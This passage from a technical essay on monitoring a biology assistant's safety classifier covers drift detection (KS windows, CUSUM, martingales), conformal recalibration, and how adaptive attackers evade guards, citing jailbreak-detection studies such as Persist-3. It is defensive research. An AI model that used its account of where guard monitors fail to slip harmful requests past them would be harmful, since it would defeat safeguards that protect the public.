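This statistic is poor at detecting small changes. If a new kind of request makes up 5% of traffic, it can't move D by more than 0.05, apart from noise. Saving more reference scores is an easy way to improve detection. In one of Leong's tests, the alarm level was 0.292 with 100 reference scores and 0.187 with 500. When 30% of the items were of a new kind, the monitor with 100 reference scores raised an alarm on 13 of 30 streams, and the one with 500 did so on all 30.

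CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations over time:

S_new = max(0, S_old + z − k)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the latest score exceeds the reference average, and k is an allowance for normal variation. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen level. Slightly raised scores can't trigger the KS window, but they accumulate in CUSUM if z averages more than k.

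Leong compared CUSUM with the KS window in a simulation of one classifier. CUSUM detected 4% contamination in at least 80% of streams, after about 930 items. The KS window reached that detection rate only at 20% contamination, after about 365 items. At 12% contamination, CUSUM detected the change in every stream after 88 items, while the KS window detected it in 55% of streams after 1,421 items. Delays in live traffic would probably be longer, because the simulation drew scores from an idealised bell curve and started each monitor exactly when the contamination began.

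For the biology company, even a 4% rise in the flag rate is large, because it could mean that harmful requests have doubled. A doubling from 0.5% to 1% of traffic would raise the flag rate from 9.4% to 9.8%. The company would need about 47,000 requests for this rise to equal three standard errors.

### False alarms over a long run

An operator who runs a daily test with a 1% false alarm rate has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests are independent. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated this problem in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They continuously checked an ordinary confidence bound that fails 10% of the time when checked once. The share of runs in which it had failed at least once soon passed 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the checks fixes this but makes real changes harder to detect.

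Test martingales avoid the problem by treating monitoring as a series of bets. For each new item, the monitor computes a conformal p-value, the item's rank among earlier items by how strange it looks. If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that p-values will be unusually small or large. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use bets that multiply the wealth by

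1 + ε × (p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1, chosen before seeing p. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45 and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the factor averages 1, so no betting strategy can expect to make money. Ville's inequality then gives

P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

An alarm level of 100 therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, however long the monitor runs. Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row would reach that level.

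A monitor that has lost most of its wealth during a year without changes will react slowly when one occurs. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the wealth of bettors who started at every past moment, including recent ones. Its guarantee is weaker, because it will eventually raise a false alarm, but on average not before c items.

| Monitor | What it guarantees about false alarms |
|---|---|
| KS window with a simulated alarm level | Nothing beyond the length of the simulated streams |
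| CUSUM | A chosen average time between false alarms, if scores are independent and the reference is accurate |
| Test martingale | A chance of at most 1/c of ever raising one |
| Shiryaev–Roberts on a martingale | At least c items, on average, before the first one |

The martingale guarantees apply only while new items are exchangeable with old ones. If biologists ask different questions at weekends, the monitor may correctly report a change that the company doesn't care about.

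Leong also tested a martingale that compares each score with 500 frozen reference scores and keeps 50 bettors active at a time. In tests, it raised false alarms on at most 1% of unchanged streams for all four classifiers, without a separately tuned alarm level for each. The long-run false alarm rate has no proven bound, partly because new bettors keep starting and each has its own chance of a false alarm. The same settings detected every abrupt shift for the two small classifiers but only 57 to 77% for the two large ones.

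### Leong's detection benchmark

Leong's main experiment tested the KS window on the same four safety classifiers as the reweighting tests. It had 800 cells (four classifiers × five kinds of new input × two window sizes × 20 random repetitions). Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 examples of the new kind. To set the alarm level, Leong ran 50 streams of unchanged prompts, recorded the highest value of D in each, and took the 97th percentile.

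A detection counted only if the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. By this standard, the monitor succeeded in 86.8% of cells. It never missed a change, so all the failures were alarms that came too early or on the unchanged stream. The average delay was 39.7 items with the 100-item window and 45.6 with the 200-item window. The delay also depended on the combination of classifier and input. Paraphrased harmful prompts took 28 to 35 items to detect with the two small classifiers and 70 to 86 with the two large ones, so operators should test the monitor on their own classifier.

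These delays are how long the monitor took to detect a change in scores. The experiment did not measure whether the guard became less accurate. The reference prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful, so a guard that correctly gave the new prompts high scores would trigger the alarm. Harmless text could also trigger it. One of the five kinds of input hid harmful passages in long texts, but the software kept only the first 1,000 characters of each text. That left only harmless text in two-thirds of them, and the monitor still detected a change.

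Depending on the classifier, 2.0% to 9.5% of unchanged 500-prompt streams set off a false alarm. If the biology assistant receives 100,000 requests a day, that is 200 streams and roughly 4 to 19 false alarms a day. To avoid this, the company would have to set its alarm level using much longer streams, which would make the monitor less sensitive.

Mixed traffic increased false alarms further. When Leong combined harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false-alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm level on a representative sample of the mixture brought it down to 2.6%. Leong had removed prompts that the classifier scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing, so real traffic could differ even more from the original reference. CUSUM's false-alarm rate rose to 100% in one run of the experiment,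 but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another run of the same experiment. Operators who want CUSUM's sensitivity should first check its false alarms on several weeks of their own traffic.

### Tracking errors with labels

With labels, a monitor can ignore changes that do no damage. Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alarm only when

lower bound on the current error > upper bound on the original error + tolerance

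The operator chooses the error to track, such as the false-positive rate or the Brier score. The lower bound must hold at all times simultaneously, so it is looser than an ordinary confidence bound. If the upper bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, and the lower bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee holds for any type of shift, provided the labelled items are independent and representative of the traffic.

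In one experiment, researchers distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways and set an alarm to go off if an image classifier's error rose by more than ten percentage points. Only moving the digits within the image consistently triggered the alarm, although to a person this is arguably the least harmful distortion. A monitor that tracked the inputs instead of the error might well have raised an alarm for every distortion.

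The biology company's upper bound on its original false-positive rate is about 11%. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the lower bound on the new rate has to pass 13%. If the true rate rose to 15%, passing 13% would take at least 1,200 labelled harmless requests from after the change, and more in practice because of the wider bound.

The test tracks the average error since monitoring began, which can hide a recent failure. Suppose the error is 5% for the first 10,000 labelled items and then jumps to 15%. The average reaches 10% only after another 10,000 items. Starting a new test at regular intervals solves this but causes occasional false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay in detecting a change is shorter when the error increases by more.

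A language model can supply extra labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the error as

average loss by model labels on unlabelled items + average of (true loss − loss by model labels) on truly labelled items

The second term removes the labelling model's bias, so the false-alarm guarantee holds even if that model labels badly. One test monitored a language model that answered questions, using one true label and 15 model labels per step. The error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. The alarm came sooner with a better labelling model, at step 461 with GPT-4.1 and step 528 with a three-billion-parameter model. These tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so an operator who allowed a smaller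 chance would wait longer for an alarm.

Prinster and colleagues instead use labels to test the assumption that only the mix of inputs has changed and that importance weights correct for this. Their monitor, a martingale, adjusts the weights after a mild shift in the mix and doesn't raise an alarm. It raises one after a concept shift, or if the inputs have moved too far for the weights to work. A second martingale tracks only the inputs, which helps to identify the cause. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have probably moved too far, and if only the first does, there has probably been concept shift. The biology company had both problems at once when it moved its guard from general chat, but this diagnosis would have identified only the change in inputs.

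They compared detection delays with the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas on three datasets, allowing each method a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The delays are in labelled items:

| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

When both methods only had to average 20,000 items between false alarms, the differences were much smaller, for example 156 items compared with 154 on bike rentals. Much of the martingale's advantage therefore comes from how each method meets the stricter guarantee. The three datasets are tables of numbers, and importance weights are easier to estimate for these than for text. With guard-model embeddings, the weights could collapse, as in Leong's tests, and the monitor would then raise alarms about harmless shifts. Weighting by subject is safer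 for the biology company.

### Adaptive conformal inference

An operator with a steady supply of labels can adjust the threshold after every item instead of waiting for an alarm. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from an ordinary conformal threshold for a target error rate α. They replace α with a working level α_t that changes with each outcome:

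α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. To limit misses, the biology company would apply this update to harmful requests and set the threshold so that a share α_t of its harmful examples score below it. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the working level α_t by 0.95 percentage points, and each detection raises it by 0.05. These changes cancel out when there are 19 detections for every miss, which is a miss rate of 5%.

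The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If the working level falls below zero, the guard flags everything, so it makes no misses and the level rises again. If the level goes above one, the guard flags nothing and the next miss lowers it. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates gives

|average error over T items − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

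where α₁ is the starting level. With a start at 5% and a step size of 0.01, the right-hand side is 96/T. About 10,000 labelled items therefore bring the average error to within one percentage point of the target.

The company could collect 10,000 labelled harmless requests for false positives in a few months. For misses, it would need 10,000 harmful requests, and at a base rate of 0.5% it would have to label about two million requests to find them. This is the worst case, and Gibbs and Candès also analyse a simplified version without random noise, in which the distance between the starting level and the right one replaces the first term of the bound. If the starting level is off by five percentage points, 500 harmful requests are enough, but finding them still means labelling 100,000 requests.

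A larger step adapts faster but makes the threshold fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 to predict the volatility of 12 stocks. Their method kept coverage near 90% throughout, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed level failed to do so. A stock's volatility is known at the end of each day, so their method had a much better supply of labels than a moderation team gets.

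Adaptive conformal inference guarantees only the average error rate over the whole stream, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes as weaker than ordinary conformal coverage. A guard that flagged everything on 19 days and nothing on the twentieth would meet a 5% limit on misses if each day had the same number of harmful requests. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this average guarantee with weighted methods, which offer a guarantee for each prediction at the time it is made. Operators who use the adaptive method should therefore also plot the weekly error rate and cap how far the threshold can move.

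### Late labels and missing labels

If reviewers take a day to label a request, each threshold update is based on the previous day's errors. At 100,000 requests a day, 500 harmful requests arrive during that delay. The working level can then overshoot by up to 500 further steps, and the same argument gives a bound of about 596/T instead of 96/T. The company can use a smaller step or update once per batch. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test also works with labels that arrive in delayed batches, but it raises its alarm later. In either case, the company should wait for a whole batch, because reviewers often finish easy requests first and early results would look too good.

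The problem is worse when only flagged requests are labeled. Reviewers then see only the harmful requests that the guard caught, so the observed miss rate is always zero. Adaptive conformal inference would raise the threshold after each harmful request they label. With 500 harmful requests a day and the settings above, the true miss rate would pass 80% within a week.

Methods for partial feedback don't automatically work when nobody reviews unflagged requests. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies streams in which the true label is revealed only if the predicted set contains it, so a missing label means the set left out the true label. Unreviewed requests also lack labels, but they are nearly always harmless, and only occasionally has the classifier missed a harmful one.

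The solution is to audit a random sample of unflagged requests and weight their labels as in the earlier labelling design. Suppose the company reviews all flagged requests and 1% of the rest, about 900 a day. Over 30 days, reviewers find about 15 misses in the sample, which represent about 1,500 misses among all unflagged requests. They also find 13,500 harmful requests among those the guard flagged, so the estimated miss rate is 10%, with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points.

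These audits cover too few items for the company to update the threshold after each one. A single audited miss counts as 100 misses, so it would lower the working level by 95 percentage points, which could take a guard from flagging almost nothing to flagging almost everything. The company should instead recompute its threshold from a month or more of weighted labels.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns only from labels it requests at random. For each input, the algorithm either makes a decision and never learns whether it was right, or requests the label and makes no decision. After each request, it calculates how every candidate threshold would have done, scales up the result to represent the inputs whose labels it didn't request, and favours the thresholds that have done best. One example in the paper is safety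 monitoring of language models, where a light classifier handles most inputs and passes some to a person or a stronger model.

The algorithm queries labels for a share T^(−1/3) of a stream of T inputs. With a million inputs, that is 1%, or 10,000 labels. If it chooses among 100 thresholds, the algorithm's error bound implies that expected coverage falls short of the chosen level by at most 5.3 percentage points, even when each query counts as a failure. Choosing queries more cleverly can't improve the worst-case rate. This is a strong result for so few labels, but it concerns overall coverage, which is a poor measure of misses when harm is rare. The proof also assumes that the inputs don't depend on the algorithm's decisions, which may be false when people learn what the guard blocks.

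### When to recalibrate, retrain or rely on people

An alarm based only on scores should never move the threshold by itself, because it doesn't reveal whether misuse has grown. After an alarm, the company can decide in this order:

1. Score a fixed set of old requests again. If their scores have changed, the vendor has changed the model, and the company can recalibrate with the labels it already has.
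2. Label a random sample of recent flagged requests and audit the unflagged ones. If the error rates are within tolerance, keep the threshold and save a new reference sample.
3. If reviewers now apply different rules, relabel the old examples before using them for anything else.
4. If the errors are too high but some threshold would meet the limits on both misses and false positives, recalibrate and move to that threshold. If only the base rate has changed, correcting the odds is enough.
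5. If no threshold meets both limits, the ranking has become worse. Retrain the guard, or calibrate each subject separately if that restores the ranking.

Human review should begin when the alarm goes off and continue until the company has enough labels to choose between raising the threshold and retraining the guard. Suppose the false-positive rate rises from 9% to 14% while detection stays at 90%, so the guard flags 14,380 requests a day instead of 9,405. If a higher threshold brings false positives back to 9% and still catches 89% of harmful requests, the company can adopt it. If it would catch only 50%, the guard needs retraining, which may take weeks. If one miss is as bad as a thousand wrong flags, the errors during retraining would be equivalent to about 259,000 wrong flags a day at the higher threshold and about 64,000 at the old one. The company should then keep the old threshold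 and pay for about 5,000 extra reviews a day. If it can't find enough reviewers with the right expertise, it can restrict the riskiest subjects until the new guard is ready.

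## When people change their inputs to avoid detection

The methods described so far assume that changes in traffic are unrelated to the guard. That is reasonable when a new university signs up, but some people who want harmful answers notice what the guard blocks and change what they send.

Suppose the biology company has set its threshold for a 5% miss rate. Later, 30% of the people who misuse the assistant move to an approach that the guard misses 60% of the time, and the rest carry on as before. The miss rate becomes

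0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60% = 21.5%

If everyone who misuses the assistant adopts the new approach, the miss rate will be 60%, even though the company calibrated the guard correctly and the guard hasn't changed. A gap this large between two approaches is plausible, since one detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested caught 96% of one attack family and 3% of another.

The rest of this example also needs a false-positive rate. At one of the two thresholds used earlier, the guard caught 90% of harmful biology requests and flagged 9% of harmless ones. At the other, it caught 60% and flagged 2%. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests each follow a bell curve, a threshold that catches 95% of harmful requests flags about 14% of harmless ones.

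### Which assumptions fail

The label shift assumption fails because harmful requests no longer look as they did. After the move, the guard's detection rate is 78.5%, but the company's formula for the base rate still uses 95%. The flag rate falls from 14.41% to 14.32%, so the formula's estimate of the base rate falls from 0.5% to 0.4%. The company would conclude that misuse had dropped by a fifth when it hadn't dropped. If it then corrected the scores for the lower base rate, the guard would let even more harmful requests through. Separate conformal limits for harmful and harmless items fail for the same reason.

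Importance weighting fails in a different way. If people avoid detection by sending requests that nobody sent before, p_source(x) is zero for those requests and the weight p_target(x) / p_source(x) is undefined. The average weight can reveal inputs missing from the source data, but these requests make up only 150 of every 100,000, so the average would fall from 1 to 0.9985, which is too small a drop to be useful.

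Sometimes the old data contains similar requests, but only from innocent people. Reviewers labelled those requests harmless, so giving them more weight makes the error worse. If the label depends on intent, this is also concept shift.

Exchangeability fails because the threshold influences the new request. Someone who revises a request until it gets through stops at a version that scores below the threshold, but the calibration examples weren't selected this way. Recalibrating on recent requests helps only until people respond to the new threshold. Even when the limit on misses holds for each request, people who keep retrying can get through, as with Conf-Guard.

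A monitor that tracks the distribution of scores can miss evasion entirely, because a harmful request that evades the guard gets the score of a harmless one. In the example, the guard flags about 83 fewer requests per 100,000, which is less than the standard error of about 111. The company would need roughly 1.6 million requests for the drop to equal three standard errors, and a manager might take fewer flags as good news. Labelled audits work better, provided reviewers recognise the new approach as harmful. With 100,000 requests a day and a random audit of 1% of the unflagged ones, reviewers would find about 32 misses in 30 days, compared with seven or eight before.

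Adaptive conformal inference keeps its long-run guarantee only if it learns about each miss, and successful evasion hides misses from everyone except an auditor.

### Evidence from newer attacks

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. The model with the best overall result, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

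These accuracy figures cover both harmful and harmless prompts, and the two sets have different proportions of each. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. Based on the published totals, Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones. The different proportions therefore explain very little of the gap, and the small sample's margin of error, 8.2 percentage points, is not large enough to account for it.

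The cause of the gap is less clear. Qwen3Guard-8B may have been trained on the public prompts, which would inflate the 91.0% figure, but Young acknowledges that the test can't prove this. The new prompts may also differ in style. They were written for the study in styles expected to succeed, so 33.8% is closer to a result on a deliberately hard test than to a forecast for ordinary traffic. At least one printed example is a general question about security that many policies would allow, so some of the "misses" may reflect a stricter policy in the study. Each of these explanations still gives a buyer reason not to rely on the public figure.

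Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how little their performance drops on new prompts. This seems wrong to me as a rule for buyers, or at least incomplete, because a guard that performs badly on familiar prompts has little room to drop.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. A guard that flagged every prompt would have scored 93% on the new set.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied slower change, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. The miss rate of a detector trained on the first month rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

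Retraining the detector every week, with its own verdicts as labels, caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% for the fixed detector. Retraining with correct labels for every request also caught 99.7%. Self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough that the detector still labelled most new ones correctly. It worked less well with only one week of initial labels and monthly retraining, catching 95.6% at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% when the labels were correct.

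The self-trained detector did poorly when attacks changed suddenly. On two families of automated attack that were absent from the data, it caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers. A self-trained detector labels the attacks it misses as harmless and then trains on those labels. A separate monitor caught 51% and 79% of the same prompts by checking whether a suspicious prompt also made a model answer other harmful questions. This monitor was worse than the detector on familiar jailbreaks, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to find new attacks for analysts to examine.

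The study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. Most of its jailbreaks came from a public website, and the researchers used the site's votes to simulate how their use changed over time. The rise in the miss rate to 5.5% therefore reflects changes in which jailbreaks were popular, and attackers trying to evade the detector could raise it faster.

### Calibrating on attacked examples

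If evasive requests will score lower than the calibration examples, the company could add some to the calibration set. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on image classifiers. They altered the calibration images to mislead the classifier, changing each pixel by at most 8 or 16 of its 255 brightness levels, and then tested on images altered by different amounts.

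Coverage rose with the strength of the attacks in the calibration set. With a 90% target, it stayed between 88% and 92% as long as the test attacks were about as strong as the calibration attacks. Stronger attacks push coverage below this range. Weaker ones push it above, which for a harm classifier means needless false positives. In theory, calibrating on stronger attacks shifts the range of attacks the method can handle but does not widen it, although Qian and Xing report that this range of attacks did widen in their experiments.

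Text has no comparable measure of strength. A small change in wording can alter a guard's score a lot, and a large change may not alter it at all. The company would have to hire people to write evasive requests and hope that real users write similar ones.

Suppose the guess is perfect, and 30% of the harmful examples in the calibration set use the new approach. If the scores for the new approach are as spread out as those for the old one, the threshold that brings the miss rate back to 5% flags 41% of harmless requests, up from 14%. The guard then misses almost no harmful requests that use the old approach and 16% of those that use the new one. If everyone switches, the overall miss rate rises to 16%, so even with a perfect guess, the miss rate depends on how many people switch.

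### Allowing for any shift up to a chosen size

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that guarantees coverage without guessing what the new inputs look like. The operator chooses a maximum distance between the old and new score distributions, and the guarantee holds for every new distribution within that distance. The text itself can be completely new, as long as its scores stay within the limit.

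The result is simplest for total variation distance. If r is the largest share of items that can move, *When Environments Shift* gives a formula equivalent to

worst-case coverage = max(0, coverage on old data − r)

For harmful requests, coverage is the detection rate. If a guard detects 95% of harmful requests and 30% of all harmful requests move, *When Environments Shift* (2026) implies that detection could fall to 65% in the worst case, a 35% miss rate. That miss rate is higher than 21.5% because the formula allows for a guard that used to catch every request that moved and now catches none of them.

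To guarantee a 5% miss rate despite the shift, the company has to aim for a lower miss rate on its old examples. The bell curves from before give the cost:

| Share of harmful requests that may move | Detection needed on old examples | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 14% |
| 2% | 97% | 18% |
| 4% | 99% | 27% |
| 4.9% | 99.9% | 47% |
| 5% or more | 100% | 100% |

Protecting against a 4% shift adds about 13,000 wrong flags per 100,000 requests. Once people can alter 5% of harmful requests to get any score, the only threshold that keeps the guarantee is one that flags every request, because all of the altered requests might receive the lowest possible score.

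Cauchois and colleagues mainly use other distances, including chi-square divergence. In terms of the variance v of the importance weights, their result for that distance is

worst-case coverage = β − √(v × β × (1 − β))

where β is the coverage on old data. If 30% of harmful requests move as in the example, v is about 3.2. The company would need to catch 99.92% of its old harmful examples, which takes about 1,300 examples to calibrate, and the guard would flag about 49% of harmless requests. This is better than flagging everything, but the method rules out scores that never occurred in the old data, since their weights would be infinite.

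*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) drops that restriction and lets every item change slightly and a limited share of items change in any way. For a guard, this could mean that any harmful request's score may fall by up to 0.05, while 2% of harmful requests may receive any score. The company would set the threshold for 97% detection on old examples and then lower it by 0.05. The share of harmful requests that can receive any score still has to be below 5%.

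In every version, the operator must choose the size of the shift in advance. Cauchois and colleagues estimate it from variation in the existing data and call this method heuristic. It may work for natural changes, but old data contains little information about how many people will respond to a threshold that didn't exist when they wrote their requests.

### Covering several known kinds of attack

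*Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (Yang and Jin, 2026) replaces the unknown shift with a list of known distributions. The method calculates a conformal p-value for a candidate label under each distribution, and keeps the label in the output if the largest p-value is at least α. A guard that used this rule would flag a request if its score was plausible for any known kind of attack. The guarantee holds for each kind and for every mixture of them, so the company doesn't need to know how common each kind will be.

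In the biology example, this limits the miss rate to 5% for both approaches, even if everyone switches. The cost is high when the guard has only one score:

| Calibration | False-positive rate | Miss rate if 30% move | Miss rate if everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old approach only | 14% | 21.5% | 60% |
| 70% old approach, 30% new | 41% | 5% | 16% |
| Each approach separately | 59% | 1.5% | 5% |

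If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a wrong flag, both stricter thresholds are still worthwhile when 30% of people move, because they reduce the loss from about 121,000 units per 100,000 requests to about 66,000. If a miss is only nine times as bad, they add far more loss than they prevent.

A better score can make the label sets smaller. Yang and Jin train one that takes all the known distributions into account, and on satellite images and medical data it gave much smaller label sets than scores trained for each distribution separately. For the company, this would mean training the guard on examples of the new approach so that it scores them higher than harmless requests.

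The guarantee assumes that people choose among the known attacks without knowing which ones the calibration happened to handle badly. Suppose there are ten kinds of attack, each calibrated on 200 examples for a 5% miss rate. By chance, the worst of them would typically have a true miss rate between 7% and 8%, and attackers who found it could all use it. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside the list, and Conf-Guard likewise failed on some strategies left out of its calibration data.

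### Persist-3

An operator who relies on a list of known attacks needs to find out when the list is incomplete. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) presents a monitor for this called Persist-3. It examines a stream of attack prompts and raises an alarm when no single known attack method explains the recent ones. A switch from one known method to another is not supposed to trigger it.

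Persist-3 takes the assistant's internal representation of each prompt, compresses it to at most 32 numbers, and measures how far it lies from the examples of each known method. It turns each distance into a p-value:

p_k = (1 + number of calibration examples of method k at least as far away) / (n_k + 1)

where n_k is the number of calibration examples. A small p_k means that the prompt would be unusual for method k. The monitor then works in three steps:

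1. For each known method, average −log p_k over the last ten prompts.
2. Take the smallest of these averages, which belongs to the method that best explains the window.
3. Raise an alarm if this smallest average reaches the alarm level three times in a row.

If the prompts do come from method k, its average is usually around 1. In the main test the alarm level was 2.556, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.08. Suppose the last ten prompts have p-values of 0.05 for method A and 0.2 for method B. The averages are then 3.0 for A and 1.6 for B, so the prompts still fit B well enough and there is no alarm. If the p-values for B also fell to 0.05, the monitor would raise an alarm after three such windows.

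Each decision depends on only the last 12 prompts, so evidence from before a switch soon stops mattering. Immediately after a switch between two known methods, however, those 12 include prompts from both, which can cause a false alarm because neither method explains all of them.

#### Detection against a cumulative rival

Qian and colleagues tested detectors with eleven attack methods and four language models, leaving out one attack method at a time. In these tests, each stream of 1,000 prompts switched to the unseen method halfway through. Persist-3 detected the switch in 45.8% of streams. SR-DKW, another detector, uses the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure to add up evidence over the whole stream, and it detected the switch in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm on any of 1,835 unchanged streams. When streams switched between known methods, SR-DKW raised false alarms in 0.3% of them and Persist-3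 in 0.6%.

When the researchers restricted SR-DKW to the last ten prompts, its detection rate fell to 0.377, so most of its advantage came from its longer memory. An operator who cares mainly about detection has a good reason to prefer it. Persist-3 has proven bounds on false alarms and detection, which SR-DKW lacks, but those bounds can be weak. For a stream that has fully switched to an unseen method,

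chance of an alarm ≥ 1 − 3 × Σ exp(−20 × Δ_k² / log(n_k + 1)²)

Here Δ_k is how far the expected evidence against method k exceeds the alarm level, and it must be positive for every known method. With ten known methods and 130 calibration examples of each, the bound is at most about 68% at the alarm level above, even if the new method produces the smallest possible p-values.

Detection depended almost entirely on how different the new method was from the nearest known one, with a correlation of 0.98 across the eleven methods. No monitor based on p-values can detect an attack that produces the same p-values as a known method, however long the monitor's memory.

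The researchers also added the monitors to existing guards, replaying recorded attacks on one language model. Once a monitor raised an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt in the stream:

| System | Successful attacks blocked | Extra prompts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| MTK alone | 39.7% | – |
| MTK with Persist-3 | 47.1% | 8.0% |
| MTK with SR-DKW | 49.7% | 10.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 alone | 30.4% | – |
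| Prompt Guard 2 with Persist-3 | 37.4% | 12.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 with SR-DKW | 40.0% | 16.1% |

The gains assume that escalation always prevents the harmful answer. Each 100 extra escalations stopped between five and eight successful attacks.

#### What the assumptions exclude

The proofs for Persist-3 require a stream made of separate stretches, where every prompt in a stretch is drawn independently from one fixed attack method and doesn't depend on the calibration data or alarm level. They don't cover gradual change or a person who changes each prompt after seeing what happened to the last one. The detection bound also doesn't apply to someone who switches methods again within 12 prompts. Qian and colleagues found that detection got worse with such short stretches but didn't disappear.

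The streams also contained only attacks, whereas 99.5% of the biology assistant's requests are harmless. Most of those harmless requests would look unlike every known attack, so a monitor run on all traffic would probably raise alarms constantly. If the company ran it only on flagged requests, about 97% of those would still be harmless, and the monitor would miss the requests that evade the guard. Running it separately on accounts that reviewers have already linked to misuse fits the method better, though it can't find people nobody suspects yet.

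## When a new category of harm appears

People who evade a guard usually want help with a harm its operator already knows about, but sometimes the harm itself is new. Suppose users of the biology assistant start asking it to identify anonymous volunteers from published genetic data. Identifying them could reveal their illnesses or family secrets. Nobody asked for this in general chat, so the guard gives these requests low scores. What the company should do next depends on whether and how its policy covers them.

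| Situation | Old labels for such requests | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The policy already forbids exposing private information, but the training data had no examples involving genetic data | None exist | Find examples and label them |
| The policy doesn't mention anything of this kind | None can be right or wrong yet | Decide whether to forbid it, then label |
| The policy used to allow these requests and now forbids them | Wrong | Relabel the old examples |

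Suppose 200 of every 100,000 requests are of this kind and the guard flags none of them. It leaves 90,595 requests unflagged, and 50 of those are harmful in familiar ways. If the policy already forbids the new requests, 0.28% of unflagged requests are harmful, five times the 0.06% the company measured before the new requests appeared, and the overall detection rate falls from 90% to 64%. If the company instead changes its policy to forbid them, both rates change by the same amounts on the day of the change, although users are sending the same requests as the day before.

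If the policy doesn't cover these requests, neither set of figures is right. The score is supposed to be the chance that someone applying the policy would label the request harmful, and here the policy provides no basis for a label. If six out of ten reviewers objected to the requests, a score of 0.6 would describe those reviewers' opinions, and another team might produce 0.3. More labels would only measure those opinions more precisely. Someone with authority over the policy first has to decide whether such requests count as harmful. A rise in the "inconclusive definition" answers that Bachar and colleagues describe is one sign that this decision is due.

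### How label-shift estimates absorb a new harm

The label-shift estimators divide all traffic among the classes they know, so they count a new harm as some mixture of the old ones. For the formula based on flags, the effect is easy to calculate. If ν is the share of traffic that belongs to the new kind and r is the share of it that the guard flags, then

estimated base rate = base rate of known harms + ν × (r − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

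With a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 9%, a new kind of harm that the guard flags half the time adds about half its true share to the estimated share of harmful requests. A kind that the guard never flags lowers the estimate, because it lowers the flag rate. In the genetic-data example, the true share of harmful requests rises from 0.5% to 0.7%, while the estimate falls to 0.48%.

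The EM algorithm has the same problem because the probabilities of the known classes must sum to one for every request. With several harm categories, requests about genetic data could look like a rise in whichever category gets similar scores, such as hacking.

### Open-set label shift

Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, add one new class to the label-shift problem. The known classes still have to follow label shift, but the new class can have any share and any appearance. The traffic is then a mixture:

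p_target(x) = (1 − ν) × p_known(x) + ν × p_new(x)

where p_known describes all the known classes together, in their current proportions. When there is only one known class, this is the older problem of learning from positive and unlabelled data. An analyst has labelled examples of one class, called the positives, and an unlabelled mixture of that class and everything else. "Positive" here just means known, so the company's positives would be its old requests, including the harmless ones.

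The traffic doesn't determine ν without another assumption. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. Suppose the traffic is 98% known and 2% new. An analyst could move half of the known requests into the "new" class and describe the same traffic as 49% known and 51% new.

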